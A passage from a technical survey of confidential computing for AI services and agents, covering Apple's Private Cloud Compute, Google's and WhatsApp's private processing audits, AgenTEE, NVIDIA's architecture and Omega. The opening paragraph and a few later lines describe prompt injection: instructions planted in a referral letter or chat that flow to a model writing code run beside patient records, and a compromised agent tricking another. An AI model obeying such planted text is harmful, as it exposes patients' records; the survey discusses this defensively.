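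The assumption about the local client is convenient for a speed test, but an office server that handles email and staff logins may be easier to break into than the enclave. Combining Secure Minions with the original Minions method would weaken the assumption further, because the clinic's server would then run code written by the cloud model. If a referral letter in the patient's file contained a planted instruction, the small model could include it in an answer, and the large model could follow it when writing code for the next round. That code would run on the same server as the complete records. Correct attestation by both chips and encryption of every message would not prevent this. The clinic would have to restrict the code to the passages it needs and deny it network access.

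## A phone checking a cloud it cannot inspect: Apple's Private Cloud Compute

With Secure Minions, the clinic has to trust the Stanford researchers' account of what the measured image does. Phone owners are in a weaker position, because hardly any of them could examine server software. Private Cloud Compute, Apple's service for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac, addresses this problem with a public record of approved software. The phone will not use a server whose software is missing from the record, and researchers can study the software listed there. Google and Meta have similar aims with Private AI Compute and Private Processing for WhatsApp, and outside firms have published reviews of both services.

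### From Apple's data centres to Google's

Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 on servers of its own design. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), an early commentary by a security firm, quotes Apple as saying that the servers use the same protections as iPhones. These include Secure Boot, which starts only approved software, and the Secure Enclave, a separate processor that protects cryptographic keys. Despite its name, the Secure Enclave does not run the language model.

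In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and tool use by agents, can run there on machines that combine NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode, Intel processors with TDX, and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's own servers remain in use. Apple also used Google's Gemini technology in its new generation of models.

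On Google's machines, Apple counts everything from the firmware and the host's operating system to the application as part of the trusted computing base, and applies its transparency and privileged-access rules to all of it. It does not rely on the usual separation between a confidential virtual machine and its host alone, because someone with privileged access to the host may still exploit side channels. This gives researchers far more code to check, but leaves a rogue administrator fewer ways to attack from outside the virtual machine. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all Google hardware in the service. For components that could leak user data, it requires attestation rooted in hardware from at least two independent vendors, so one stolen vendor key should not be enough to pass off a fake server as genuine.

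These protections were incomplete at first. *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (MacRumors, 2026) reported that Apple planned to phase in the full set during the test period. In July, *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* (Christoffel, 2026) described a new request for users' consent. *Apple now asks users before sending Apple Intelligence requests to Google Cloud* (Mint, 2026) quotes one version: "Your text will be sent to Google Cloud to generate shapes." Users can agree once or for all such requests.

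Apple promised to update its Security Guide, the main technical description of the service, later in 2026. The original guide, introduced in Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, covers the software in Apple's own data centres, so outsiders started with much less information about the machines at Google. Ernst & Young's *2025 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2025) covers Apple's controls over the system that provisions the service from July 2024 to July 2025, so it also predates the move.

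### What Apple requires of a server

Apple applies the same five requirements to both kinds of server. One of them, stateless computation, requires a server to use a request only to answer it and to keep nothing afterwards. On Google's machines, Apple regularly replaces the running copy of the shared inference software, which limits how long leftover data or an intruder could remain. Statelessness also removes the rollback problem, because the enclave stores no old memory for an operator to restore. An agent that keeps notes from earlier appeals can work this way only if the clinic's own server stores the notes and sends the relevant ones with each request.

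The second requirement, enforceable guarantees, calls for technical limits where other services rely on staff rules. Apple's original description, *Private Cloud Compute*, rules out any dependence on outside components for the core guarantees. Phones therefore encrypt their requests to the server, not to the equipment in front of it. Performance figures and error logs, which most operators collect freely, must pass through mechanisms that protect users' data.

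The ban on privileged runtime access is aimed at Apple's own engineers. They must have no interface that bypasses the protections, even during a serious outage, and no way to load extra software into a running server. According to Apple's account, quoted by the technology writer Gruber (2024), the servers have no remote command line, interactive debugger or developer mode, and Apple leaves out the tools needed for debugging.

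The other two requirements are non-targetability (an attacker cannot steer a chosen user to a compromised server) and verifiable transparency (outsiders can check Apple's claims). Both depend on what the phone does before it sends anything.

### How a request reaches a server

Arcium's *Beyond Apple’s Promises*, a blog post by a privacy-technology vendor, outlines the main steps of a request:

1. The phone selects candidate servers and obtains their attested measurements and public keys.
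2. It checks that each measurement appears in Apple's public log, and drops any server that fails.
3. It encrypts the request to the keys of the remaining servers, so the load balancer that passes the request on cannot read it.
4. It sends the encrypted request through a relay that another company runs. The relay sees the user's internet address but not the content, and Apple's side receives the request without the address.
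5. A server decrypts the request, runs the model and returns an encrypted answer.

The relay is there to prevent targeting. Suppose that an attacker controls *k* of *N* servers and that requests reach servers at random. The probability that at least one of a user's *r* requests lands on a bad server is then

*P* = 1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)^*r*

With 5 bad servers among 10,000, this comes to 0.05 per cent for a single request and about 5 per cent for a hundred. If the attacker could recognise the user and choose the server, one bad server would be enough to read all of that user's requests. Non-targetability forces an attacker who wants one person's data to compromise a large part of the service, which takes more effort and is easier to notice, though it does not make any individual server harder to break into.

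Hiding the address is not enough, because a request can carry other identifying details. WhatsApp's service also uses a relay, but at first Meta supplied the public keys that phones use to encrypt requests to the service. Meta could have given one user a unique key and used it to recognise that user's requests. Two reviews found this flaw independently: *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) and *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025). Phones now fetch the keys from Fastly, the company that runs the relay.

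Collusion would also defeat the scheme. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, Fastly and Cloudflare operate Apple's relay and could work with Apple to identify a user and route that person to a compromised server. Google uses the same two companies for its relay, and Meta uses Fastly for its relay and Cloudflare for its log, so a court order or a serious breach at either company could affect all three services.

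The clinic could not easily copy this protection, because a relay works by hiding a user among many others, and an enclave rented only for the clinic has one customer. The operator would know whose records were inside, however they were routed there.

### What a public log adds to a hash

Publishing a hash of the approved software image does not stop a dishonest vendor from targeting one person. The vendor could build a second image that copies that person's requests, and present its hash as the approved one only to that person's phone. Everyone who compared the measurement with the hash they were given would still find a match. If the phone instead accepts only measurements that appear in a public log, the vendor would have to list the second image publicly before using it, and could not delete the entry afterwards.

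Many such logs hash their entries in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, until a single value represents the whole log. A proof that one of *n* entries belongs to the log needs only about log₂ *n* hashes, or 20 for a million entries, so a phone can check it without downloading the log. Any change to an old entry changes the final value, but this helps only if everyone sees the same value, which independent observers have to confirm by comparing their copies.

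Phones running WhatsApp instead rely on a signature from Cloudflare. Hess and colleagues list this dependence on one honest party among their minor findings. Meta replied that an attacker would need both Meta and Cloudflare to cooperate, and that later versions would let phones verify the log cryptographically.

A log entry shows that an image exists, but understanding the image takes further material.

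| What the vendor publishes | What outsiders can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Log entry with a hash | Which images phones may accept | What any of these images does |
| The image itself | The exact program behind the hash, which researchers can run and take apart | The purpose of code that is hard to follow without its source |
| Source code | How the developers meant the program to work | Whether the vendor built the image from this source |
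| A reproducible build | That this source produces this image | Whether anyone has found the flaws in it |

Apple publishes its software images and research tools and pays for reports of flaws. It has promised the same for the machines at Google, including access to live servers in a research mode. Arcium objected that most of the original service's source code remained proprietary.

Hess and colleagues advised Meta to commit to a maximum delay between logging an image and releasing it, because in the meantime phones may trust software that no outsider has seen. A permanent log also keeps its entries for old images with known vulnerabilities. Bakos Lang and colleagues found that phones running WhatsApp did not check the age of a log proof, so an attacker could have kept using such an image indefinitely. Proofs for images now expire after three weeks.

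### Google's Private AI Compute

Google's service, which dates from November 2025, runs Gemini models for features on its Pixel phones. Google's *Private AI Compute* gives two examples: Magic Cue, which offers timely suggestions, and summaries of voice recordings. The models run on Google's own accelerators, called TPUs, behind enclaves on ordinary processors.

In Google's system, the phone's main check differs from Apple's because the phone relies on Google to verify Google's servers. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, a review by the security consultancy NCC Group (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), describes the process. The phone's software contains a fixed public key. A Google system called Keystore holds the matching private key and uses it only for a server that presents a valid token. Another Google system, Borg Prime, issues the token after checking the server's attestation.

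The reviewers judge that the design protects strongly against rogue employees, because no single insider should be able to subvert Keystore, Borg Prime or the TPUs. Google as a whole could still expose user data, for instance by having Borg Prime issue a token to an altered server. Anderson and colleagues call this unavoidable, since whoever designs the chip could build in a way to extract data. Their argument holds for the hardware, and applied equally to Apple's first servers. It is a weaker reason to leave the software check to Google, because if phones consulted a public log, Google would at least have to disclose an altered server image.

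Google publishes hashes of its server programs, but at the time of the review, verifying them required access to Google's internal systems, so only Google and auditors it invited could do so. Google's technical brief presents the outside review as a first step and puts deeper independent verification on its roadmap. Google told the reviewers that it planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence and to extend its bounty programme to the service.

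The review produced 11 findings, none above medium severity. Two of the three medium ones allowed an attacker to exhaust a program's memory. The third concerned timing: if only one person contacts the service at a given moment, Google can link that person's login to the request that follows. Google replied that the traffic of many users hides such links. The reviewers accepted that this makes the attack difficult, but still ranked timing as the most prominent privacy risk because a lone insider could attempt it with little chance of detection.

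Some checks were light. The reviewers lacked the permissions to confirm for themselves that crashed programs left no memory dump, so Google demonstrated this over a shared screen. They also reviewed more than 370 permitted connections to other internal services, with limited background on what each service does. Trail of Bits lists another audit, from September 2026, of the service's server-side memory.

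### WhatsApp's Private Processing

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that Meta's servers cannot read them, which means the servers normally cannot summarise a long group chat. In *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), Meta announced an optional service that summarises chats inside enclaves, and promised that independent researchers could verify it continuously. One enclave receives the messages and forwards them to a second, where a model writes the summary. A third checks the summary against Meta's standards. The enclaves use AMD SEV-SNP, with NVIDIA GPUs for the models.

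Trail of Bits and NCC Group both reviewed the system in the first half of 2025. The table lists their reviews alongside the review of Google's service.

| | Private AI Compute: Anderson and colleagues | Private Processing: Hess and colleagues | Private Processing: Bakos Lang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 100 person-days | 12 engineer-weeks, plus 5 engineer-days on fixes | 115 person-days |
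| Scope | Architecture, attested connections, front-end server, relay, log, crash handling, outgoing connections | Design, infrastructure, phone and server code, attestation, virtual-machine images | Design, cryptography, attestation, log, virtual machines, GPUs, models and their instructions |
| Findings | 11: 3 medium, 4 low, 4 informational | 28: 8 high, 4 medium, 4 low, 12 informational | 21 |
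| Outcome | All 11 marked as reported, with some fixes in progress | 16 resolved, 4 partly resolved, 8 unresolved | 16 fixed; 4 low and 1 informational left open |
| Main exclusions | The AMD-based confidential-computing platform, phone apps | Physical attacks, the relay and log monitor, AMD and NVIDIA firmware and drivers | Outside companies' services and key management, third-party code |

These counts can't be used to rank the services. Several of WhatsApp's high-severity findings concerned the AMD-based virtual machines, a layer the Google review did not cover. The reviewers also used different scales. NCC Group combines the damage an attack could do with its difficulty in one risk score, whereas Trail of Bits rates difficulty separately, so a damaging but difficult attack can still be rated high severity.

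Two of the high-severity findings involved inputs that the measurement did not cover. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that the virtual machine read a file of settings after the hardware had taken the measurement. An insider at Meta could have added a setting that loads a malicious library, which could then have copied every message. The measurement also left out the tables in which a host describes its hardware to an operating system, so a hostile host could have invented a device with access to the virtual machine's protected memory.

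In both cases the phone would have received a genuine signature and a measurement from the public log. Publishing the image would not have exposed an attack in progress, because the harmful part came from outside the image. Meta now restricts the settings to a fixed list with harmless characters. It has also added the expected hash of the hardware tables to the measurement, which the virtual machine checks against the real tables at start-up.

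Other high-severity findings concerned checks that the software skipped or did badly. Phones accepted the version that the firmware reported, although compromised firmware could report a false one. Meta now has phones compare the reported version with a certificate from AMD. The virtual machines that ran the models did not verify the GPU's attestation, but now do so before starting. Attestation reports also contained no fresh value, so an attacker who had stolen a report and its keys could have impersonated the service indefinitely.

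Meta fixed the last problem by adding the phone's random number from the TLS handshake to each report. This stops simple replays but not the relay attacks that Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues found. Trail of Bits now recommends a scheme like the one in the IETF draft on attestation after the handshake.

The same article opens by saying that Meta has patched all of the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model, but by its own count, two of the eight high-severity findings were only partly resolved. One is that outsiders cannot yet rebuild the images from source, though Meta has moved to more open-source components and records where each part of an image comes from. Bakos Lang and colleagues conclude that users must trust Meta not to hide malicious behaviour in the parts that are not open source.

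The other partly resolved finding is that a phone could not distinguish Meta's processors from other genuine AMD processors, so anyone who extracted the keys from one such chip anywhere could have posed as a Meta server. Meta now records the certificate of each processor it uses in a Cloudflare log. NCC Group's reviewers considered hardware attacks infeasible as long as the log includes such device identities. Hess and colleagues were less satisfied because a log entry does not show outsiders whether someone tampered with the chip before Meta installed it. They asked for documented custody of every processor and tamper-evident protection for the servers. Apple's ledger of Google hardware addresses the same risk, but it also depends on how carefully someone checked the machines before adding them.

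The summarising model has no tools, so an instruction planted in a chat can do little more than distort the summary or add a misleading link. The clinic's enclave agent does have tools, and neither WhatsApp review tested a system of that kind. Both reviews also describe software that Meta was still developing in early 2025. The phone checks the current image every time it connects, but not whether any reviewer has examined that version.

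## Protecting the agent on local hardware: AgenTEE and self-hosted confidential machines

In the designs described so far, the user's device checks the cloud before sending anything. The enclave agent usually cannot check the device in return, so it cannot verify whether the office server runs the clinic's software or an altered copy. Secure Minions avoided this problem by assuming that attackers cannot run code on the client.

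Anyone, or any malware, with administrator rights on the office server can replace the local agent's program or edit the agent's copy of the shared policy, for example by adding an unapproved search service to the list of permitted tools. A signature on the agent's messages does not reveal either change, because the signing key is on the same machine. A sandbox can limit what the local agent does, but an administrator can switch the sandbox off.

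If the enclave agent holds only the clinic's own records, an altered local agent mostly harms the clinic and its patients. The risk is greater if the enclave agent also holds a tool provider's credentials or other clinics' data. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *CCC response to NIST-2025-0035*, a submission to the US standards institute, warns of "confused deputy" attacks, in which a compromised agent tricks another into sharing sensitive data. The consortium wants agents to attest to each other in every exchange, so that access depends on the code an agent runs as well as on its identity.

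Most local machines cannot do this because they lack the confidential-computing features of server processors, though ANSSI notes that older versions of Intel's SGX were available on consumer hardware.

### How AgenTEE splits an agent into realms

Many phones already have a TEE called TrustZone, from the chip designer Arm. It mostly runs small services chosen by the manufacturer, such as face recognition and copy protection for films. TrustZone suits an agent poorly because it divides the memory in advance and gives outside developers little access. ANSSI leaves TrustZone out of its analysis of confidential computing because TrustZone cannot measure the code it runs and prove the result to a remote party.

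Arm's newer Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) removes these limits by letting a device create confidential virtual machines, called realms, whenever enough memory is free. The hypervisor still allocates memory and processor time to realms, but trusted firmware called the Realm Management Monitor checks what the hypervisor does to them. The monitor has about 27,000 lines of code, compared with about 300,000 for the hypervisor, which CCA removes from the trusted computing base.

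*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) uses CCA to run a complete agent on a user's device. It assumes that different companies supply the agent, the model and the applications, and that none of them trusts the others or the device's operating system. Each component therefore gets its own realm.

| Component | What it handles | What it cannot read |
|---|---|---|
| Agent realm | The user's request, the standing instructions, the agent's memory and the model's answers | The model's weights and the applications' credentials |
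| Model realm | The weights, the prompts it receives and its working cache | The agent's code and stored memory |
| Application realm | Its own credentials and program logic, and the requests the agent sends it | The weights, the agent's code and the other applications' secrets |
| Ordinary operating system | The user's input and the answers on the screen | The memory of any realm |

The components start as follows:

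1. The device loads a publicly available image into each realm, and the trusted firmware measures it.
2. Each realm opens an encrypted connection to the company that supplies the component and presents signed attestation evidence.
3. The company checks the evidence and sends its secrets, such as the weights, the standing instructions or the agent's code.
4. The realms attest to each other and then exchange messages through shared memory that the operating system cannot read.

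The third step creates a problem for anyone else who relies on the attestation. If the agent's code arrives after the measurement, the evidence identifies only the public image that loaded it. The clinic's enclave agent could then verify which loader was running on the office server, but not which code enforced the policy there. To fix this, the clinic could put its policy enforcement point in the public image, or the loader could measure and report everything it loads.

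The shared memory comes from CAEC, an earlier system by some of the same researchers. AgenTEE divides each shared region into channels that carry messages in one direction at a time. These channels prevent eavesdropping, but they deliver whatever the sender writes, so an instruction planted in text from a guideline application reaches the model intact. The agent's supplier also has to trust the program in the model realm, because that program receives the standing instructions in readable form.

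AgenTEE protects the suppliers better than it protects the user. Abdollahi and colleagues assume that users trust their own device, including the operating system that passes on their requests. On the clinic's server, malware in that operating system could read the records before they reach the agent realm and change the diagnoses on the way. The realm would still attest correctly, but the agent would draft the appeal from false information. The malware could not, however, alter the agent or a copy of the policy inside the realm, a guarantee that an ordinary server cannot give the enclave agent.

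### A speed test on a board without CCA

Abdollahi and colleagues report that no hardware with native CCA support was commercially available, so they tested AgenTEE on a Radxa Rock 5B, an inexpensive single-board computer, using OpenCCA, an open-source prototype of CCA. The test therefore gives a rough idea of speed but doesn't show whether finished CCA hardware would withstand an attack.

The AgenTEE paper compares AgenTEE with the same software in two ordinary processes and in two ordinary virtual machines. The tests used two agents, a chatbot and a travel planner, and each ran with two small models. The table shows the median time for nine queries, measured from the agent's request to the model's complete answer.

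| Agent and model | Ordinary processes | Ordinary virtual machines | AgenTEE | Overhead compared with processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, GPT-2 Medium | 93.45 s | 96.29 s | 98.25 s | 5.1% |
| Chatbot, Llama 3.2 1B | 277.80 s | 284.90 s | 289.55 s | 4.2% |
| Travel planner, GPT-2 Medium | 163.82 s | 168.99 s | 170.77 s | 4.2% |
| Travel planner, Llama 3.2 1B | 462.31 s | 473.26 s | 485.18 s | 4.9% |

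For the last row, Abdollahi and colleagues give an overhead of 4.08 per cent, but the times they report give 4.9 per cent. Their headline figure of less than 5.15 per cent still holds, but it covers the whole query. The highest overhead for the model's calculation alone was 6.57 per cent. Ordinary virtual machines added 2.4 to 3.2 per cent, and the realms added another 1.1 to 2.5 per cent.

The absolute times are a bigger obstacle. The Llama model, with about a billion parameters, took almost five minutes to answer a chatbot question and eight minutes to plan a trip. Abdollahi and colleagues expect much shorter times on modern phones, and a planned extension of CCA would let realms use GPUs and similar chips. The test involved only an agent realm and a model realm, and it didn't measure start-up, attestation or the overhead of adding application realms.

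CCA has since begun to appear in servers. Microsoft says its Cobalt 200 processor implements it, and at its Build conference the company announced an early-access preview of virtual machines on this chip (Microsoft, 2026). These machines run in Azure, so they don't help a clinic that wants to keep the hardware in its office. WikiChip Fuse's *Arm Introduces Its Confidential Compute Architecture* explains that Arm introduced CCA as an optional feature of its Armv9.2 design, so buyers of phones and laptops can't rely on the processor generation alone to tell whether a device has it.

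### Keeping a model secret from the owner of the server

Instead of sending records to a cloud, the clinic could run the large model on its own server. If the model is proprietary, its owner then has to consider that the clinic might steal it. NVIDIA has published a reference architecture for this situation. Its *Introduction* argues that a cloud service protects the model, open weights on the customer's machines protect the data, and confidential computing can protect both.

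Under this arrangement, the enclave agent runs in the same building as the local agent, and the model owner relies on attestation to protect its weights from the clinic. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes how the enclave gets the key to decrypt the weights. The model owner builds and signs the image, encrypts the weights, and loads the decryption key and a release policy into a key manager on the premises of the customer, here the clinic. The customer sets up the hardware and launches the image, and the key manager sends the key to the enclave once the processor, the GPU and the image have passed attestation.

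The customer controls the launch, but a machine whose launch has been altered gets no key. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists changes that should lead to a refusal, including a different disk image, start-up firmware or number of virtual processors.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides control and trust among several parties. In the clinic example, the main ones are as follows.

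| Party | What it controls | What others trust it to do | What it must not obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model owner | The image, the encrypted weights and the key-release policy | Define the approved software | The clinic's infrastructure, stored data and operational logs |
| Clinic, as owner of the data | Which records go in, who may use the service and what it keeps | Set the rules for the data | The unencrypted weights and their keys |
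| Clinic's IT staff or contractor | The server, its firmware, the launch and the network | Launch the machine correctly and keep it available | The weights, the keys and the enclave's decrypted memory |
| Supplier of the confidential-computing software | Attestation and measurement tools, and the start-up part of the image | Measure correctly and supply patches | The model's keys, unless it runs the key service |
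| Operator of the key manager | The reference values and the settings for key release | Enforce the policy and keep an audit record | Administrative access to the server, by default |

The key manager needs the most care because it may be in the clinic's own building. A clinic employee who could change its reference values could approve an altered image and use it to obtain the weights. NVIDIA says the architecture does not protect against a compromised administrator of attestation or key release. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* uses products from the security company Fortanix for both functions and gives the model owner control of the key policy. Fortanix can also run its services in its own cloud, which would put them outside the clinic's control but make the clinic depend on an outside connection.

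The clinic also takes a risk, because the model owner built the image that will process its records. The encryption that hides the weights from the clinic also hides what the image does with those records. NVIDIA says the architecture does not protect against a malicious image, vulnerable model software or an application that logs its users' data. It considers full source-code review unnecessary in many cases, but says high-assurance deployments may need reviews, outside audits or reproducible builds, especially where code handles customers' data, which here includes patient records.

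The clinic still controls the network, so it can block every outgoing connection except those for attestation, key release and approved tools. A malicious image could hide some data in that permitted traffic, but it could not send records anywhere else. The clinic also has to protect the rest of its server from the image. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* warns operators that a model owner's software may contain malicious code or try to break out into the host.

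A self-hosted model can still become unavailable before the appeal deadline. It will not start if the key manager fails or the model owner disables the key. NVIDIA describes the disabled key as a failure at start-up, so a server that already holds the key in memory might keep running until its next restart. Cost is another obstacle, since the validated example in NVIDIA's documentation has eight GPUs with 96 gigabytes of memory each, which would suit a hospital group better than a single clinic.

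### Why physical possession matters

The architecture's threat model also excludes physical attacks, which is a serious gap when the machine's owner is the adversary. The clinic could open the server, attach probes to the lines between processor and memory, and work undisturbed for weeks. ANSSI notes that chip vendors also exclude such attacks from their security targets. The clinic would need to succeed only once, because the model owner cannot recover copied weights by disabling a key.

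The architecture can stop an administrator from reading disks or memory with ordinary tools. If the hardware's owner has laboratory equipment, the model owner needs other safeguards, such as tamper-evident seals, inspections and a contract with penalties. The model owner could also keep its most valuable model off customers' premises.

The Confidential Computing Consortium distinguishes cloud hosting from edge hosting, which means running software on or near the user's own equipment. It considers an untrusted host the main danger in a public cloud, and TEEs highly effective against it. Edge devices may have fewer controls around them than a restricted data centre, so TEEs give them only partial protection against physical attacks, depending on how well the device resists tampering.

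Moving the work from a cloud to the clinic's own server therefore keeps the clinic's records out of reach of the cloud provider's staff, but it puts the model owner's weights at greater risk. The weights are now in a building that the clinic controls, without the guards, cameras and access rules of a professional data centre.

### What a TPM, a phone or an app can prove

A local machine without realms can still give the enclave agent some evidence. Most business computers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security component that stores keys and records how the machine started. In measured boot, each program computes a hash of the next one before starting it. The TPM combines this hash, *m*, with the current value of a register:

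*R*(new) = Hash(*R*(old) ‖ *m*)

The symbol ‖ means that the TPM joins the two values before hashing them. Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a value of its choice, so the result depends on every program in the sequence. The TPM signs the register's value together with a nonce from the enclave agent. The agent compares the register's value with the value for the clinic's approved installation.

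Measured boot often stops after measuring the operating system's kernel. The operating system can also record later programs, including the local agent, but then the list of approved values changes with every update. A TPM does not shield the agent's memory, so an administrator can alter the program after it starts. The Confidential Computing Consortium therefore requires confidential-computing hardware to isolate the workload as well as report on the machine.

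A TPM is also vulnerable to a relay attack, in which malware on the office server forwards the nonce to a clean laptop and returns the laptop's signed answer. To prevent this, the clinic has to register the office server's TPM key in advance. If the TPM is a separate chip, someone who can open the server may still be able to tamper with its connection to the processor and send it the hashes of a clean start.

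Phone key attestation covers a single cryptographic key. Secure hardware in the phone, which on many Android devices is TrustZone, generates the key and keeps it from leaving. The phone can present a certificate that shows how it stores the key, whether it started an approved operating system and which security updates it has. This evidence suits approvals, so a doctor could use such a key to sign off an appeal before the enclave agent sends it to the insurer.

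App attestation checks whether a request comes from a genuine copy of a developer's app. Apple and Google both offer it, mainly on phones and tablets. The developer's server receives a signed statement and checks that it belongs to the current request. App attestation makes modified apps harder to use, but it cannot detect every compromised operating system, and the enclave agent has to rely on Apple's or Google's judgement.

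| Evidence from the clinic | What the enclave agent may conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| TPM measured boot on the office server | The registered server started the approved firmware and kernel | Whether someone has altered the local agent, its policy or the records since then |
| Key attestation from a doctor's phone | A key held in a genuine phone's secure hardware signed the approval | Whether the doctor made the approval and saw the same text that the phone signed |
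| App attestation from the clinic's mobile app | Apple or Google considers the app a genuine copy | Whether the operating system is sound and the records are true |
| A CCA realm on a future office server | The approved image started in isolated memory | Whether code loaded later is sound, and whether the records were true when they arrived |

None of this evidence shows that a diagnosis is correct or that a text contains no names. The enclave agent should therefore run its own de-identification filter on everything it sends to outside tools, even if the local agent has marked the text as de-identified. It also needs its own copy of the policy, which it should change only after checking a signature made with a key kept off the office server. With these safeguards, malware on that server could still ruin the appeal but could not turn off the filter in the enclave.

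## Several agents and tools inside one attested machine: Omega

The enclave agent in the clinic example is a single program that uses one model. Many cloud applications instead combine several agents whose parts come from different companies. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) gives the example of a firm with two agents. A compliance analyst receives sensitive employee data and writes summaries, and a retrieval agent finds records to support the analysis. The analyst runs the firm's own code but depends on another company's language model and on an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the firm uses to adjust the model to its task. The retrieval agent uses the firm's internal services, a fraud-scoring service and a database of regulations.

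The firm learns little about this application from attesting the virtual machine. The measurement identifies the image, which may contain only an operating system and a program that fetches everything else later. Replacing the adapter after that would change the summaries without changing the measurement. Even if the image contained every part, the firm would get a single hash and could not tell which supplier's part had changed. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a study of how organisations govern machine identities, names Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and Arm CCA as the most mature attestation technologies for agents, and all three isolate whole virtual machines.

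Bodea and colleagues built Omega, a system that runs many agents in one confidential virtual machine, measures their parts separately and checks what the agents do. Giving each agent its own confidential virtual machine is slow and wasteful. Each machine takes about 18 seconds to start, and SEV-SNP allows only about 500 on one server. SEV-SNP also encrypts each virtual machine with its own key, which, as Forough and colleagues point out, prevents two of them from sharing confidential memory. Agents in separate machines therefore have to exchange encrypted network messages.

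### Three privilege levels

SEV-SNP can divide a virtual machine into privilege levels, with level 0 the most privileged. The processor records which levels may access each page of memory, and software at a more privileged level sets the permissions for less privileged ones. Omega uses three of these levels.

| Level | Software | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Trusted monitor | Measures the other software at start-up, stores the results in a virtual TPM and sets memory permissions |
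| 1 | Trusted Agent Platform and agent orchestrator | Run the agents, control the GPU, storage and network, and enforce the policy |
| 2 | Agents and language-model service | Do the firm's work, without direct access to the network |

A compromised analyst at level 2 cannot switch off the policy check at level 1 or alter the measurements at level 0. However, the levels do not separate the analyst from the retrieval agent, because both run at level 2. Omega places each agent in a sandbox called a trustlet, which has its own address space. The platform at level 1 configures the page tables that keep the trustlets apart.

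This separation is only as strong as the software at level 1, which in the prototype includes Linux and an orchestrator written in Python. A serious flaw in that software could expose every agent in the machine, whereas with one virtual machine per agent, the same flaw would normally expose one agent at a time.

The language model runs on an NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode, and the platform attests the GPU before use. A separate service holds the weights and adapters, so agents can send prompts but cannot copy the model.

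The analyst can request a document from the retrieval agent only through the orchestrator, which checks the message against the policy and then either delivers it through shared memory or returns an error. Calls to outside tools also go through the orchestrator, but the platform then sends them over the network. Omega supports two common protocols for these messages: the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to one another.

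### Protecting stored memory and logs from rollback

For each application, Omega keeps an append-only log of launches, tasks, model requests, tool calls and policy decisions. Users receive the relevant entries with each result and can check that they came from a genuine Omega instance. An auditor can later use the log to see whether the analyst stayed within its rules.

Omega stores this log on disks that the cloud operator owns, and encryption alone does not stop the operator from replacing the log with an older copy. If the log has 120 entries and the operator restores a copy of the disk from when it had 100, those 100 entries are genuine and decrypt correctly, but the record of the last 20 actions is gone.

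To detect this, the platform adds a number from a trusted counter to each entry before encrypting it. The counter can only go up. When the platform reads the log back, it compares the entries with the counter. A log that ends at 100 fails the check if the counter is at 120. The agents' long-term memory uses the same store and has the same protection.

The counter must be out of the operator's reach. Bodea and colleagues cite earlier designs for such counters but do not test this part of Omega separately. Forough and colleagues say Omega only partially covers freshness.

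### Differential attestation

Omega's attestation protocol separates parts that rarely change from parts that change with every task. Bodea and colleagues call it differential because each new report requires only the measurements Omega does not already have.

The protocol starts when the machine boots. The processor measures the trusted monitor, which loads the firmware, and the firmware loads the platform. The virtual TPM records a hash of each, and the boot continues only if the hashes match reference values inside the monitor. The platform then attests the GPU.

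Before sending its first request, the firm sends a nonce, *n*. The platform generates a key pair for an encrypted connection and obtains a report from the processor. In the notation used earlier for attestation evidence, this report is

*P* = Sign(*K*; *m*, *p*, *n*, *c*), with *c* = (*H*(*G*), *H*(*Y*))

Here *m* is the measurement of the trusted monitor, *G* the GPU's attestation report, *Y* the platform's public key for the connection and *H* a hash function. The firm also receives *G*, *Y* and the virtual TPM's measurements. Because the processor signs the hash of *G*, nobody can swap in a report from a different GPU. The hash of *Y* ties the connection to this machine. The firm does all this once and then reuses the connection.

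The first time an application runs, Omega fetches the agent code, model, adapters and supplier's policy from a registry. It hashes each one and keeps the hashes in protected memory. For the analyst, they combine with the platform's measurements into one identity:

*I* = (platform, analyst code, language model, adapter, supplier's policy)

After each task, Omega hashes the input, the policy that the firm sent with the request, and the result. It returns these new hashes with the stored ones and a fresh nonce. The analyst's identity stays the same when it handles a second employee's file, so Omega hashes only the new file, the request's policy and the summary. The retrieval agent has its own identity, with the same platform measurements but a different code hash. If the model's supplier releases a new version, the model's hash changes, but the firm can see that its own code and adapter have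 not changed.

| Part | When Omega measures it | Delay in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Platform, including the GPU | Before the user's first request | 8.3 s |
| Language model | At first use | 15.6 s |
| Agent | At first use | 1.6 s |
| Input and result | For every task | About 0.2 s |

Attestation therefore adds almost 26 seconds to the first task and 0.2 seconds to each later one, as long as nothing has changed. However, reusing a stored hash gives weaker assurance because the hash, like a launch measurement, does not reflect later changes in memory.

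Omega's attestation covers outside tools less well. Bodea and colleagues list attestation of tools and MCP servers among Omega's defences, but the fraud-scoring service runs on another company's computers. Unless that company also uses an enclave, Omega has no trustworthy measurement of the service's code, though it can still authenticate the server and restrict what the agents send there.

Bodea and colleagues also checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for proofs and attacks in a model of a protocol. The attacker in the model can read, change and drop any network message. For platform attestation, they proved that

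the user accepts key *s* ⇒ a genuine Omega instance established *s*, and the attacker does not know *s*

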